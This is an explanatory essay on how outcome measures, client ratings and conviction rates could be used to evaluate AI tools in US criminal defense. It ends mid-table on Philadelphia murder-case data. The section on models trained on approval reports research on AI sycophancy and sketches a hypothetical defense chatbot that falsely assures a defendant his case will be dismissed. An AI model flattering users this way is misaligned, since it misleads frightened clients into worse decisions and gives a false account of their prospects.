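# What an AI Criminal Defense Tool Should Optimize: Convictions, Sentences, Pleas, Speed and the Client's Goals

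## How criminal defense works and where AI tools fit in

In the United States, a person who faces a serious criminal charge and cannot afford a lawyer has a right to one at public expense, which the Supreme Court established in state courts in *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963). Over the past few years, defense lawyers have started to use AI tools that transcribe police video, search old briefs, draft letters or estimate the likely length of a sentence. Anyone who builds or buys such a tool has to judge whether it helps the defendant. The outcome of the case is the natural evidence to use, but many people make decisions in a case before it ends, and what a defense lawyer can change differs from step to step.

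### From arrest to sentence

Procedure varies by state and in federal court, but the order of events is similar nearly everywhere. After an arrest, the defendant has a first appearance before a judge, usually within a few days. The judge explains the accusation, finds out whether the defendant can afford a lawyer, and decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail (pretrial detention). A defense lawyer can argue for release or for lower bail, the money a defendant puts up as a guarantee of returning to court. The argument rests mostly on ordinary facts, such as a job, an address, or a sister who will drive the client to court. Some courts hold this hearing without a defense lawyer present.

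The prosecutor decides what to charge, and the same facts often support more than one charge. Grabbing a phone out of someone's hand might be charged as theft or as robbery, and the sentences can differ by years. A lawyer who reaches the prosecutor early with a witness or store video can sometimes get the charge reduced or dropped. For felonies, the more serious crimes, many states require either a preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for the case to continue, or a vote by a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears mainly from the prosecutor. The defense can question witnesses at a preliminary hearing but can do very little in front of a grand jury.

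Then the prosecution hands over its evidence, which lawyers call discovery. It may include police reports, lab results, the contents of a phone and many hours of body-camera video. The defense lawyer goes through it, sends an investigator to find witnesses if the budget allows, and looks for evidence that the police obtained illegally, for example by searching a car without good cause. The lawyer can ask the judge to exclude such evidence by filing a motion to suppress. Sometimes the prosecutor has no case without it and drops the charges. But someone has to notice the illegal search first, and a lawyer with no time to watch the video must rely on the police report alone.

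More than 95% of convictions come from plea bargains, according to *The Sixth Amendment in the Age of Data*, an essay that proposes an AI system for public defenders. The defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter charge or sentence than a trial would probably bring, and the difference is called the plea discount. The lawyer negotiates with the prosecutor, and video evidence of an illegal search can give the lawyer leverage even if no judge ever rules on the search. The lawyer also advises the client on the strength of the evidence, the sentence that would follow a conviction at trial, and the collateral consequences, which are effects of a conviction outside the sentence, such as deportation or the loss of a job or home. The client decides whether to plead guilty.

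Good advice about whether to take a plea depends heavily on the place. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University interview study, reports one defender's view that misdemeanor clients in Washington, D.C. have almost no reason to take a plea. The immediate penalties there are minor, and a guilty plea leaves a lasting record.

If there is no deal, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt to a jury or, in some cases, to a judge alone. The lawyer helps choose the jury, cross-examines witnesses and presents the client's side. After a conviction or a guilty plea, the judge sets the sentence within the range the law allows, which can be wide. The federal sentencing guidelines have been only advisory since a 2005 Supreme Court decision. The Defender Services Office's *An Introduction to Federal Sentencing* explains that the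 decision gave judges far more discretion. So the lawyer gives the judge reasons for leniency. One defender in the Princeton interviews described a client who had grown up with a violent father. Because of that history, the judge could sentence the client one degree lower, in a range of three to five years instead of five to ten.

Court records reduce all of this to a disposition, the way the case ended: dismissal, guilty plea, acquittal or conviction at trial. An outcome measure is a number computed from these results to train or judge a lawyer, an office or a tool. It leaves out much of the defense work. When a lawyer negotiates a robbery charge down to theft, or finds a plea that won't get the client deported, the record shows a guilty plea, the same entry as for a lawyer who did nothing.

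### Three kinds of lawyer, three kinds of caseload

A public defender is a salaried lawyer in an office that represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. Appointed counsel is a private lawyer whom a court or program assigns to such a defendant and pays by the case or the hour. Retained counsel is a lawyer whom the defendant hires and pays. Some states rely mainly on salaried offices and others on private lawyers, who take cases through court appointments, government contracts or programs that nonprofits manage. Some public defenders carry hundreds of cases a year. An appointed lawyer may have fewer cases but almost no support. One lawyer in Washington State, for example, told Cheong and colleagues that the only legal database available was the free one that comes with bar membership.

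Results for the three groups of lawyers are hard to compare because the groups get different clients. People who can pay for a lawyer are more likely to have a job and an address, which help defendants get out of jail before trial. Someone just above the poverty line may pay for a lawyer only if the case looks winnable, and otherwise take the free one. When the police arrest two people together, a defender's office can usually represent only one of them because their interests may conflict, so the court appoints a private lawyer for the other.

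A made-up example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose two equally good lawyers each win a dismissal in half the cases where the prosecution's evidence is thin and in a tenth of the cases where it is solid. The public defender has 100 cases, 20 of them thin, and gets 10 + 8 = 18 dismissals. The retained lawyer has 100 cases, 80 of them thin, and gets 40 + 2 = 42. The retained lawyer's dismissal rate is more than twice as high, even though the two are equally skilled. Selection bias is a false difference like this one, which arises because the lawyers or tools being compared handled different kinds of cases. It can also make the retained lawyer look worse, for instance if the people who manage to pay for a lawyer are the ones in the worst trouble.

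AI tools have the same problem. If lawyers use a video tool mainly for cases with a lot of video, those cases will be serious ones, and the clients will get longer sentences than average whether or not the tool helps. If richer offices buy the tool first, it will look good because those offices have more money.

Researchers can sometimes avoid selection bias by using a natural experiment, in which a real-world rule, such as assigning lawyers by rotation, divides people into groups almost at random so that their results can be compared. In Philadelphia, for example, such a rule sent roughly one in five murder defendants who could not afford a lawyer to the public defender and the rest to appointed counsel. On average, the two groups should have had equally strong evidence against them, equally long records and equally harsh judges, so a large difference in their results is hard to attribute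 to anything except the lawyers. If a clerk could steer difficult cases to a trusted lawyer, however, the comparison would again suffer from selection bias. The findings also may not hold for places or kinds of cases that the rule did not cover.

### What the tools do now

Most documented use of AI in criminal defense is for evidence review. *Parity in Practice* (Clark, 2026), a white paper for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, describes several offices. Kentucky's public defenders use JusticeText, a program that turns body-camera footage and other recordings into searchable transcripts, and they report saving hours per case. Colorado's public defenders have used a similar product, Reduct, to mark key clips and make court exhibits. In 2023, the Los Angeles County public defender's office began working with Amazon Web Services on software that reads scanned documents, picks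 out the useful pages and extracts charges, maximum sentences and witness details, aiming to cut manual data entry by up to 85%. Axios' *Putting AI to work for public defenders* (2024) reports that about 65 public defender offices were using JusticeText by late 2024.

Offices were still buying AI tools in the autumn of 2026. In September, the board of Lancaster County, Nebraska, approved up to $876,900 for its public defender and up to $1,050,780 for its prosecutors to buy a system from Axon, a company best known for Tasers and police body cameras. Chris Dieger, the public defender, said his office would use it to build timelines, track where officers and cruisers were, and bring together store videos in different formats (Adcox, 2026, *Lancaster County Approves AI Technology for Prosecutors and Public Defenders*). In Ventura County, California, both sides use AI cautiously, according to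 the headline of a Pacific Coast Business Times article (*AI used cautiously by VC prosecutors, public defenders*, 2026).

Legal search is the next most common use. New Jersey's public defender has its own search engine, the OPD Resource Library. A lawyer types in a legal question and gets the most relevant of thousands of appellate briefs and hundreds of internal documents. Stammbach and Henderson, who built it with the office, stress in *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully* (2026) that defenders already consulted and trusted these documents. The tool only retrieves text that people wrote, which removes the risk of invented citations. Their earlier tests showed that off-the-shelf systems do not always work well on public defenders' material.

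The same office also has a general chatbot from the state's technology department. Staff use it for first drafts of memos, letters and policies, but not briefs. Clark writes that AI can also draft a sentencing memorandum, which argues for a lighter sentence, though an invented precedent there could mean years more in prison for the client. Communication with clients is a smaller use. Some lawyers ask a chatbot to rewrite a letter at a sixth-grade reading level, and Dieger hopes to use AI to translate letters for clients who do not speak English.

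Tools that provide sentencing statistics come closest to addressing case results. Several products use federal records of past sentences to show what happened to similar defendants, so that a lawyer can argue that the prosecutor's request is out of line with those sentences. Clark's example is the Federal Sentence Predictor from SentencingStats.com. The law firm Dynamis offers a free tool of this kind, and its *Guide to White-Collar Criminal Defense* warns that the tool "will not predict your sentence" and shows only the range for comparable people. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Judiciary Sentencing Information* also describes an official platform made for judges.

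It matters a great deal which sentences such a tool counts. Carlton Fields' *Sentencing Commission Data Tool Is Deeply Flawed*, a critique on the law firm's website, faults the Sentencing Commission's platform for leaving out sentences without prison. When the critique includes them for one combination of offense and criminal history, probation is the most common sentence, at almost 23% of cases, which a judge looking only at prison terms would not see.

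### What defenders think AI is good for

The Princeton study gives the fullest account of what defenders want. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Cheong and colleagues held 14 interviews with 17 practitioners: 16 current or former public defenders, six of whom now teach law, and one investigator. In each interview, participants worked through a realistic case and answered open questions. The researchers had expected to talk mostly about legal research, but they learned from the early interviews that it was a small part of the job. They ended up dividing the work into five areas: evidence investigation, legal research and writing, client communication and support, courtroom representation, and defense strategy.

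The 17 were most enthusiastic about using AI for evidence. Sixteen were eager for help making sense of discovery, especially through transcripts and summaries, and eight wanted a tool that could find a moment in a video, such as when an officer reads the suspect's rights. Eight thought AI could help them survey large amounts of law. Four already used it, or were open to using it, to make messages to clients clearer, but nearly all said lawyers could not hand client conversations over to it. For court, they saw little use for AI beyond preparation, since a lawyer cannot stop in the middle of an argument to check an answer.

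Participants thought AI was least suited to strategy and courtroom work. Strategy means deciding whether to file a motion, which story to tell, and when to bargain. A few participants could imagine a tool that lists the pros and cons of each option or finds weak points in the prosecution's case, but they raised more objections than uses as a group. "I think I have more experience than ChatGPT does in representing clients," one said. Participants said strategy depends on knowing the local judges and prosecutors, on talking a case through with colleagues, and on what the client wants. They also considered it the most confidential part of the file.

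This matters when choosing how to measure a tool, because convictions, pleas and sentences depend heavily on strategy, where these lawyers least want to use AI. The work they would gladly give it, finding the relevant four minutes in twelve hours of video, is only indirectly connected to the verdict.

The sample is small, at 17 people, and may not be representative. The researchers wrote to more than 150 attorneys individually, but few answered, and only one federal office arranged interviews. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to agree, and law professors are over-represented. The researchers stopped finding new categories of work after about ten participants, which supports the list of five areas, but the counts are not estimates of percentages across the profession. Opinions may also have changed since the interviews. Most participants (59%) had never used AI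 for professional work, whereas 62% of Texas attorneys of all kinds reported using it in the State Bar of Texas' *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026), up from 30% two years earlier. Some of the reluctance had more to do with cost, office rules and, above all, confidentiality than with the technology. Nine participants also complained about the quality of the output, but models have improved quickly.

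### Where an outcome measure gets in

Defenders often told Stammbach and Henderson that the goal of public defense is the best possible outcome for the client. No court database records that, so people use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. Proxies are unavoidable and often fine, but a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

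Careful defense lawyers probably file more motions to suppress, because they watch the video evidence and find the illegal searches, so the number of motions is a reasonable sign of careful work. But if an office rewarded that number and gave its lawyers a tool that drafts a motion in a minute, the number would rise sharply. Most of the new motions would be boilerplate, judges would learn to skim them, and a client who really had been illegally searched would be worse off than before.

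An outcome measure can influence an AI tool at four points, and a bad measure does different damage at each. The deepest is the training signal, the score developers use to adjust a model so that its answers score higher. A bad score there shapes every answer, and the lawyer reading them may be unable to detect it. In New Jersey, the developers trained the search models to find relevant briefs, a modest goal, and a lawyer can check whether a brief is relevant by reading it.

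An office can also use a measure to test a tool before buying it. A mistake at that stage costs money and leaves the office with the wrong product, but it doesn't change the model. Offices currently have little to test with. Cheong and colleagues found no public benchmarks that would let a defender's office check whether a vendor's tool performs as promised. New Jersey could run several rounds of evaluation because it had a university partner.

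After an office buys a tool, a supervisor might use a dashboard to track cases closed, pleas entered or hours saved, by lawyer and by month. A lawyer who knows that the dashboard counts closed cases may give different advice in the next plea discussion, even if the software has not changed.

The last point is the vendor's sales claim, where case results already appear. JusticeText's *Closing the technology gap in our justice system*, a page of customer stories, opens with lawyers who use the product "to achieve fairer outcomes for their clients" and has a headline about turning eight hours of footage into an acquittal. The story is plausible. A Connecticut public defender used the program to clip and present moments from the cameras of 13 officers. But the company picked a case that ended well, and nobody can know how the jury would have voted if the lawyer had found the clips by hand. Claims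 about time are more modest and easier to check. Sonday, a legal-technology founder writing for Thomson Reuters, says JusticeText saves users nearly 50% of their time, though that figure doesn't show what the lawyers did with the hours saved.

There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a deployed defense tool on case outcomes to get better results for clients, though vendors do not have to publish their methods, so a private exception is possible. The closest tools are sentence predictors, which do rely on past outcomes. Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and several partners went further with a prototype that estimates a federal defendant's risk of an especially long sentence from factors that should not matter, such as race or the party of the president who appointed the judge, as the ACLU of Florida explains. To build it, they first had to model the usual sentence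 for a given offense and record. In Government Technology's *Criminal Justice Algorithm Predicts Risk of Biased Sentencing*, one of the researchers suggested that this first model might help defense lawyers see how courts had treated comparable cases.

A tool can accurately predict the length of a sentence without helping the defendant get a better result. The records behind the federal tools are also incomplete. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 ASC Data Usage Tips* (2025), they contain no dismissals, no acquittals and no information on how prosecutors made their decisions. A model trained only on those records would have no examples of defense lawyers getting a case dismissed.

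## What defendants want and whether their ratings can measure it

To call a measure misleading, one must first say what it should have measured. For criminal defense, much of the answer comes from American law, which lets the client choose the goal and the lawyer choose most of the ways to pursue it.

### Decisions that belong to the client

States adopt the American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct with changes of their own. Model Rule 1.2(a) requires a lawyer to follow the client's decisions about the objectives of the case and to consult the client about the means. In a criminal case, the client also decides what plea to enter, whether to waive a jury trial and whether to testify. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer* has nearly the same wording. The line between objectives and means is blurry.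 The commentary *§4.3 RPC 1.2* points out that testifying and waiving a jury would usually count as means, yet the rule leaves both to the client.

Lawyers decide matters such as which witnesses to call and which motions to file, but the client decides how to plead. An AI tool's plea recommendation therefore affects the client's decision, unlike a suggested motion, which helps with the lawyer's own.

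The U.S. Supreme Court's *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018) shows that a client can forbid his lawyer to admit guilt, even when he faces the death penalty. Robert McCoy was accused of killing three members of his estranged wife's family, and he insisted that he had been out of state. His lawyer, Larry English, found the evidence overwhelming and thought that admitting the killings gave McCoy the best chance of avoiding execution. English told the jury that McCoy was the killer, over McCoy's repeated objections, and the jury returned three death verdicts. The Court ordered a new trial by six votes to three. It accepted that English's plan might have been a reasonable way to save McCoy's life, but McCoy may have cared most about not admitting to killing his family, or may have found life in prison not worth living and preferred to risk death for a small chance of exoneration.

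McCoy did not have to show that the admission changed the verdict, because taking the decision away from him was itself the violation. But this protection depends on the defendant speaking up. In an earlier case, *Florida v. Nixon*, a lawyer conceded guilt for a client who had barely responded when the lawyer explained the plan, and the Court found that the lawyer had not overridden the client's wishes. Many defendants say very little to a lawyer they have just met, so the lawyer has to find out what their goal is.

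### Why the constitutional minimum is a poor goal

The Constitution also sets a minimum standard for defense lawyers. In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant who wants a conviction or death sentence overturned because of bad lawyering must prove that the lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness. The defendant must also show a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors, meaning a probability high enough to undermine confidence in the outcome. Judges must strongly presume that the lawyer acted reasonably. The Court later applied the same test to advice about plea offers.

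The facts of the case show how little the test requires. The defendant, Washington, had pleaded guilty to three murders. Before the sentencing hearing, his lawyer talked to him and, by telephone, to his wife and mother, but did not look for other character witnesses or request a psychiatric examination. Fourteen friends, neighbors and relatives later swore that they would have testified. The Court upheld the death sentence, finding that the lawyer's choices were reasonable and that, given the evidence, better work would not have changed the sentence.

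A tool designed only to pass this test could miss half the useful evidence and still pass if the prosecution's case was strong enough to win anyway. The Court wrote that the guarantee's purpose "is not to improve the quality of legal representation", only to ensure a fair trial.

Rulings under *Strickland* are also a poor measure of how well lawyers perform. The Court told judges to reject a claim on the second part of the test whenever that is easier, without deciding whether the lawyer did a good job, so a rejected claim may reveal nothing about the lawyer. The Innocence Project's *When the Defense Fails* (2010) looked at the first 255 wrongful convictions that DNA testing overturned. At least 20% of the defendants had argued on appeal that their lawyer was ineffective, and courts rejected 81% of those claims. Some of the lawyers may have done competent work and lost because an eyewitness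 was mistaken, so the figure doesn't mean courts were wrong 81% of the time. Still, the fact that an office has never lost such a claim is weak evidence that its lawyers do good work.

### Whose goal should count

The law supports following clients' stated wishes. It also makes practical sense, because clients serve the sentence and know things that aren't in the case file, such as who will look after a sick parent or which conviction would mean losing a nursing license. But people state their wishes under terrible conditions. Someone who has spent three nights in jail may say "just get me out" and regret it for decades. Others misunderstand the plea offer, or are too young or too ill to weigh it.

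That is why some lawyers would rather pursue what they believe is in the client's interests. An experienced defender has watched hundreds of people take or refuse similar deals and knows which choices they came to regret. English could have made this argument in good faith. But lawyers also have interests of their own, such as a lighter caseload and a good working relationship with the prosecutor, and they can easily mistake these for the client's. A tool trained to imitate lawyers' judgments about what is good for clients would learn the same mistakes, and nobody could see them in its output.

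Another possible goal is an accurate verdict, but a defense tool that aimed for accuracy would undermine it. Trials are supposed to test the evidence. If the tool worked less hard whenever the client looked guilty, the prosecution's evidence would go untested in the cases where everyone was already convinced, including the ones where everyone was wrong. The goal is still attractive, because courts exist to convict the guilty and free the innocent, and a lawyer who challenges weak evidence helps them do it. *Strickland* comes close to adopting it by making a "just result" the benchmark for judging a lawyer's work. But there is no reliable record of who was really guilty, so developers could train only on verdicts. An accurate verdict also does little to settle whether a guilty person should get three years or ten, which is what most plea negotiations are about.

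Finally, a government that pays for the defense might want it to protect public safety or save money. Every hour a lawyer spends on a hopeless trial is an hour that another client doesn't get. Lawyers at a pilot public defender office in Edinburgh pleaded their clients guilty earlier than private lawyers did, and more of their clients were convicted. Sherr, one of the evaluators, suggests in *Bringing the Good News from Ghent to Aix* that this may have served the court and saved public money. The early pleas did not help the roughly 7% of clients whose cases the prosecution might later have abandoned.

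The prosecutor and the judge already look after public safety, and only the defense lawyer owes loyalty to the accused. There is more reason to consider cost, because it limits how many hours an office can give each client, but it is a bad reason to steer any client toward a plea.

The most defensible target is therefore what the client wants after a lawyer has explained the choices and their likely consequences. This lets the client make the decision with the benefit of the lawyer's knowledge.

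### Putting one client's goal into numbers

To compare options, a lawyer or a tool can write the client's goal as a weighted sum. Measured as a cost, so that lower is better:

**Cost = C + r·R + d·D + t·T − h·H**

C is the expected number of months in custody. R is the criminal record, scored as 1 for a felony, 0.4 for a misdemeanor and 0 for no conviction. D is the probability of deportation, a risk that lawyers have had to warn noncitizen clients about since *Padilla v. Kentucky* (2010). T is the number of months until the case ends. H is 1 if the client gets to tell their story in court and 0 if not. The weights r, d, t and h convert the other four terms into months of custody. If a client would serve up to four months to avoid a felony record, r = 4.

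Two invented clients face the same felony charge, are out on bail and have the same options. Offer A is a guilty plea to the felony with probation. Offer B is a plea to a misdemeanor with six months in jail. A trial would take place in eight months, with a 60% chance of conviction and a 20-month sentence if convicted, so the expected sentence is 12 months. Both clients have r = 4, t = 0.25 and h = 1. One is a citizen, so deportation isn't a risk. The other has a green card and a family in the United States, and is willing to serve 60 months to avoid deportation.

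| Option | C | R | D (noncitizen) | T | H | Cost to the citizen | Cost to the green card holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer A: felony, probation | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | **4.0** | 52.0 |
| Offer B: misdemeanor, six months | 6 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 7.6 | **10.6** |
| Trial | 12 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 8 | 1 | 15.4 | 44.2 |

The citizen should take Offer A, a felony with no jail time, and the green card holder should take Offer B, a misdemeanor with six months in jail. A tool that minimized jail time would recommend Offer A to both, and the green card holder would face an 80% chance of deportation. A tool that minimized the seriousness of the conviction would recommend Offer B to both, and the citizen would spend six months in jail to avoid a felony record that he or she minds less than jail.

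The choice between offers rarely depends on exactly how many months of jail would be as bad as deportation, a number nobody can give precisely. In this example, Offers A and B are equally bad for the noncitizen when d = 4.8. So the lawyer only has to learn whether the client would serve about five months to avoid deportation, and most people with family in the country could answer that immediately.

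The formula has three weaknesses. First, averages hide risk, because a client who goes to trial here would serve either 20 months or none, never the average of 12. A parent who would lose custody of a child after serving a year may refuse that risk whatever the average is. Second, weights change, especially when a client gets out of jail and can think. Third, a weighted sum assumes that enough of one thing can make up for the loss of another. McCoy did not want to admit the killings under any circumstances, and a tool should treat a demand like that as a fixed limit and compare only the options that respect it.

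### What clients say about their lawyers

Client surveys give a fairly consistent picture of what defendants value. The largest recent one, in the Oregon Public Defense Services Commission's *Strategic Insights Report*, drew 754 responses in about 2022. Clients named listening and communication as the most important qualities in a public defender. Asked for one thing their lawyer should improve, 19% said communication, the most common answer, and only 1% wrote something like "get me out of jail". Clients also suspected that plea deals suited their lawyers more than them.

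Smaller studies have similar findings. *Correlates of Satisfaction Among Clients of a Public Defender Agency* (Sandys and Pruss, 2017) found that clients were generally satisfied, and more so when they reported good communication, investigation and advocacy. *Attorney-Client Communication in Public Defense*, which draws on interviews with 22 clients, links satisfaction to prompt, repeated and complete communication. *Centering Clients In Public Defense Research* (Foxen, 2025) describes a 2025 listening session where people with direct experience of the system talked about not being heard and about collateral consequences. So there is good reason to include being heard in the formula, alongside what a court record would show.

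People may say this in surveys but really care about the sentence. The best test of that is still *Procedural Justice in Felony Cases* (Casper, Tyler and Fisher, 1988), which reanalyzed interviews with men charged with felonies in Baltimore, Detroit and Phoenix in the 1970s. An interviewer had spoken to each man shortly after arrest and again when the case was over. The analysis covers the 411 who were convicted, 72% of them by guilty plea. About half went to jail or prison.

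The researchers tested whether procedural justice, the sense that the process was fair, mattered to people with so much at stake. They built a 16-item scale from questions such as whether the lawyer listened, the prosecutor was honest and the judge was unbiased. They used this scale, the length of the sentence and defendants' views of how their sentences compared with other people's to predict whether defendants felt fairly treated overall. Procedural justice had a standardized coefficient of 0.40, meaning a defendant one standard deviation higher on the scale scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on overall fairness, other things equal. The coefficient for time behind bars was 0.19. The results were similar among the 209 men who were locked up.

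Casper and colleagues claim only that process matters as well as prison, not that it matters twice as much. They point out that one opinion tends to predict another better than a number of months does, and that a 16-item scale is more reliable than a single question. More surprisingly, defendants who had a trial did not find the process any fairer than those who pleaded guilty. But most of the trials took place before a judge alone and lasted half a day or less, so a full jury trial might have felt different. Defendants who spent more time talking with their lawyer tended to find the process fairer, though many of the men reported less than 30 minutes in total.

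### Where ratings go wrong

The same study shows the first problem with using ratings as a score. Men with longer sentences thought the process had been less fair. The correlation was 0.39, higher than for any of the nine other factors the researchers checked, such as race, treatment by the police and time spent with the lawyer. In Oregon, clients often judged their lawyer mainly by the result. "Win my case," one wrote. "That's all I care about it." A lawyer who gets cases with thin evidence will get good ratings along with the dismissals, which is selection bias again. There is also the least evidence about the happiest clients. Casper and colleagues had to leave out 183 men whose cases ended in dismissal, many of whom never had a lawyer or a real hearing to rate.

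Ratings also reflect things that neither the lawyer nor a tool can change. Defendants whom the police had treated badly during the arrest later rated the lawyer, prosecutor and judge, as a group, as less fair. In Edinburgh, clients whom the court system sent to the public defender without a choice gave lower ratings than clients who chose to go there. Both groups rated their lawyers below private ones. By contrast, *Burnaby, British Columbia Experimental Public Defender Project* (Brantingham and Corrado, 1981) found similar satisfaction with public defenders and private lawyers. If defendants can resent a lawyer because they had no choice, they can resent a chatbot for the same reason and will rate it lower even if its advice is good.

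Average ratings can also mislead. Oregon's clients rated 17 statements from 1 to 5, and most picked one of the two extremes. "My attorney did a good job" averaged 3.01, a middling score that reflects the views of few who answered. A tool could raise that average by pleasing clients who were already fairly content, while those who never heard from their lawyer still gave a 1.

The worst problem is that clients can't see many of the mistakes that hurt them. A defendant who pleads guilty in the second week will never learn that the prosecutor would have dropped the case in the third month. A client can't tell that the lawyer skipped the part of the video that showed an illegal search. Sherr describes an unusually direct test from England and Wales, though it covered civil cases, not criminal ones. Researchers had actors with made-up problems make 45 visits to law firms and advice agencies, then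 gave the actors' notes to expert lawyers. One actor praised an adviser on an employment problem as "very helpful, reassuring and personal". The experts thought the adviser didn't know enough law to do the job and called the session "a good example of touchy feely advice".

The actors got poor advice or none in at least half of the debt, housing and employment visits. Yet when the same project surveyed real clients of these services, between 74% and 86% gave positive answers to questions such as whether the adviser listened and stood up for their rights. The two groups brought different problems, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the large gap suggests that clients have trouble judging legal skill. Criminal clients probably aren't much better placed to judge it.

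### Models trained on approval

A human lawyer who wants good reviews can shade the truth a little, and an AI model trained on ratings can learn to do it systematically. A good deal of research now covers this behavior, called sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters the user when it should not. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal conduct. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. Participants still rated the flattering models higher in quality (PsyPost, *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*), so a developer who looked only at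 the ratings would have picked the more harmful model.

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this makes flattery worse when flattering answers are more common among the high-scoring answers than among the chatbot's answers in general. Suppose that 30 of every 100 answers flatter the user, but 6 of the 10 highest-scoring ones do. Training the chatbot toward its highest-scoring answers will then push the share of flattering answers from 30% toward 60%.

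How often the condition holds is less clear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three large collections of human preferences and found that people favored validating answers only somewhat on average. Ties were common, and the preference for agreement was often largest where the user was right. Whether training on such data increases flattery therefore depends on the topic, the user and how the developers collected the ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on whether models already flatter before they are trained on preferences. It also cites a comparison of 17 models in which preference training increased sycophancy, while larger size and training in reasoning made models more resistant. OpenAI has already had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering, according to *Position* (2026),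 which argues for models that serve users' long-term well-being.

A defendant is close to the worst case for a system trained on user ratings, because he is frightened, eager for good news and unable to check the law. Suppose one tells a defense chatbot that the officer never read him his rights, so the judge will have to throw the case out. He is usually wrong. The usual remedy is to keep his answers to police questioning out of the trial, and the rest of the evidence stays in. The correct answer will disappoint him, but he will give five stars to an assurance that he has a powerful argument. He may then turn down a good plea offer because of that assurance, and his rating will already be in the training data by the time he learns it was wrong.

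Offices can make ratings more useful by changing when and what they ask. Sandys and Pruss tried to question clients twice, early in the case and after it ended, because the verdict can't affect the early answers. Gratitude or anger is also less likely to affect answers about specific events, such as whether the lawyer called back or explained the offer, than answers to "how satisfied are you?" Someone other than the client needs to judge legal quality. *Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson, 2003) describes how experienced lawyers in the English project graded closed files on a five-point scale against written criteria, and a second reviewer regraded about a quarter of the files to check consistency. A defender's office could grade an AI tool's advice the same way.

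It could also test what clients understood. Before deciding on a plea, the client would explain in their own words what the offer includes, what could happen at trial and how likely a conviction is. A lawyer who had not advised them would then check the answers against the file. A client may give a low rating to whoever delivered bad news and still answer correctly, or be happy with a chatbot that flattered them and get the odds wrong.

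## Conviction and dismissal rates

Court records show fairly reliably whether a case ended in a conviction, whereas clients can misjudge a lawyer's skill, so conviction and dismissal rates are the obvious measures for scoring a lawyer or a tool. But a serious case usually involves several charges, which can end differently. "Conviction rate" can therefore be defined in several ways, and a lawyer can rank best in the office on one definition and worst on another.

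### Five ways to count

The broadest definition counts a defendant as convicted if he pleads guilty to any charge or is found guilty of one at trial. A man accused of murder who pleads guilty only to carrying an illegal gun counts the same as a man convicted of murder. A narrower definition counts only a conviction on the top charge, the most serious one the prosecutor filed, so the gun plea counts as a success. Some researchers add up how many of each defendant's charges end in a guilty plea or verdict. The dismissal rate is the share of cases that the prosecutor drops or the judge throws out. The acquittal rate is the share of trials that clear the defendant of every charge, so it leaves out the large majority of clients, who never go to trial.

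Suppose three lawyers each represent 100 similar clients, all facing one count of robbery and three lesser counts. Ortiz bargains hard over the charge. She gets 10 dismissals and 80 pleas to a single count of theft, and wins 2 of 10 trials. Hale prefers to go to trial. He gets 10 dismissals and 40 pleas to robbery alone, and wins 20 of 50 trials. Reed checks the evidence early and gets 20 dismissals, but 76 of her clients plead guilty to robbery after the prosecutor agrees to drop the lesser counts. She wins 2 of 4 trials. Clients who lose at trial are convicted on all four counts.

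| Measure | Ortiz | Hale | Reed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 88% | **70%** | 78% |
| Guilty of robbery | **8%** | 70% | 78% |
| Guilty counts per client | 1.12 | 1.60 | **0.84** |
| Cases dismissed | 10% | 10% | **20%** |
| Trials won | 20% | 40% | **50%** |

Ortiz has the highest overall conviction rate and the worst trial record, yet most guilty clients would want her, because theft can carry a sentence years shorter than robbery. An innocent client might prefer Hale. Reed ranks first on three of the five measures, but more of her clients are convicted of robbery than anyone else's.

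Real court data are just as ambiguous. In *Assembly-Line Public Defense*, Abrams and Goonetilleke (2025) analyzed more than 9,000 Philadelphia felony cases from 2014 to 2016. Prosecutors dropped at least one charge in 62% to 64% of cases, depending on the group, but about 70% of defendants were convicted of at least one charge. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least roughly a third of defendants had a charge dropped but were convicted of another. An office that counted every dropped charge as a dismissal would report all of these cases as successes.

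### The Philadelphia murder cases

The strongest evidence on what a defense lawyer can change comes from Philadelphia, which assigned murder cases by rotation. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, followed 3,157 defendants who faced murder charges between 1994 and 2005 and could not afford a lawyer. A court clerk used a log to assign one in five cases to the city's public defender, the Defender Association of Philadelphia, but skipped its turn when it already represented a codefendant or had another conflict of interest. The public defender ultimately received 480 defendants, and appointed counsel received 2,677.

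Anderson and Heaton compared the two groups on 29 traits fixed before assignment, such as age, neighborhood and criminal record, and the differences were consistent with chance. The table gives the results by initial assignment, followed by two estimates of the public defender's effect. An asterisk marks estimates too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Result | Assigned to appointed counsel | Assigned to public defender | Preferred estimate | Ordinary regression |
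|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | −4 points* | −3 points* |
| Guilty counts | 2.36 | 2.24 | −0.24* | −0.20 |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | −11 points | +1 point* |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | −16 points | −5 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | −2.6 years | −0.7 years |
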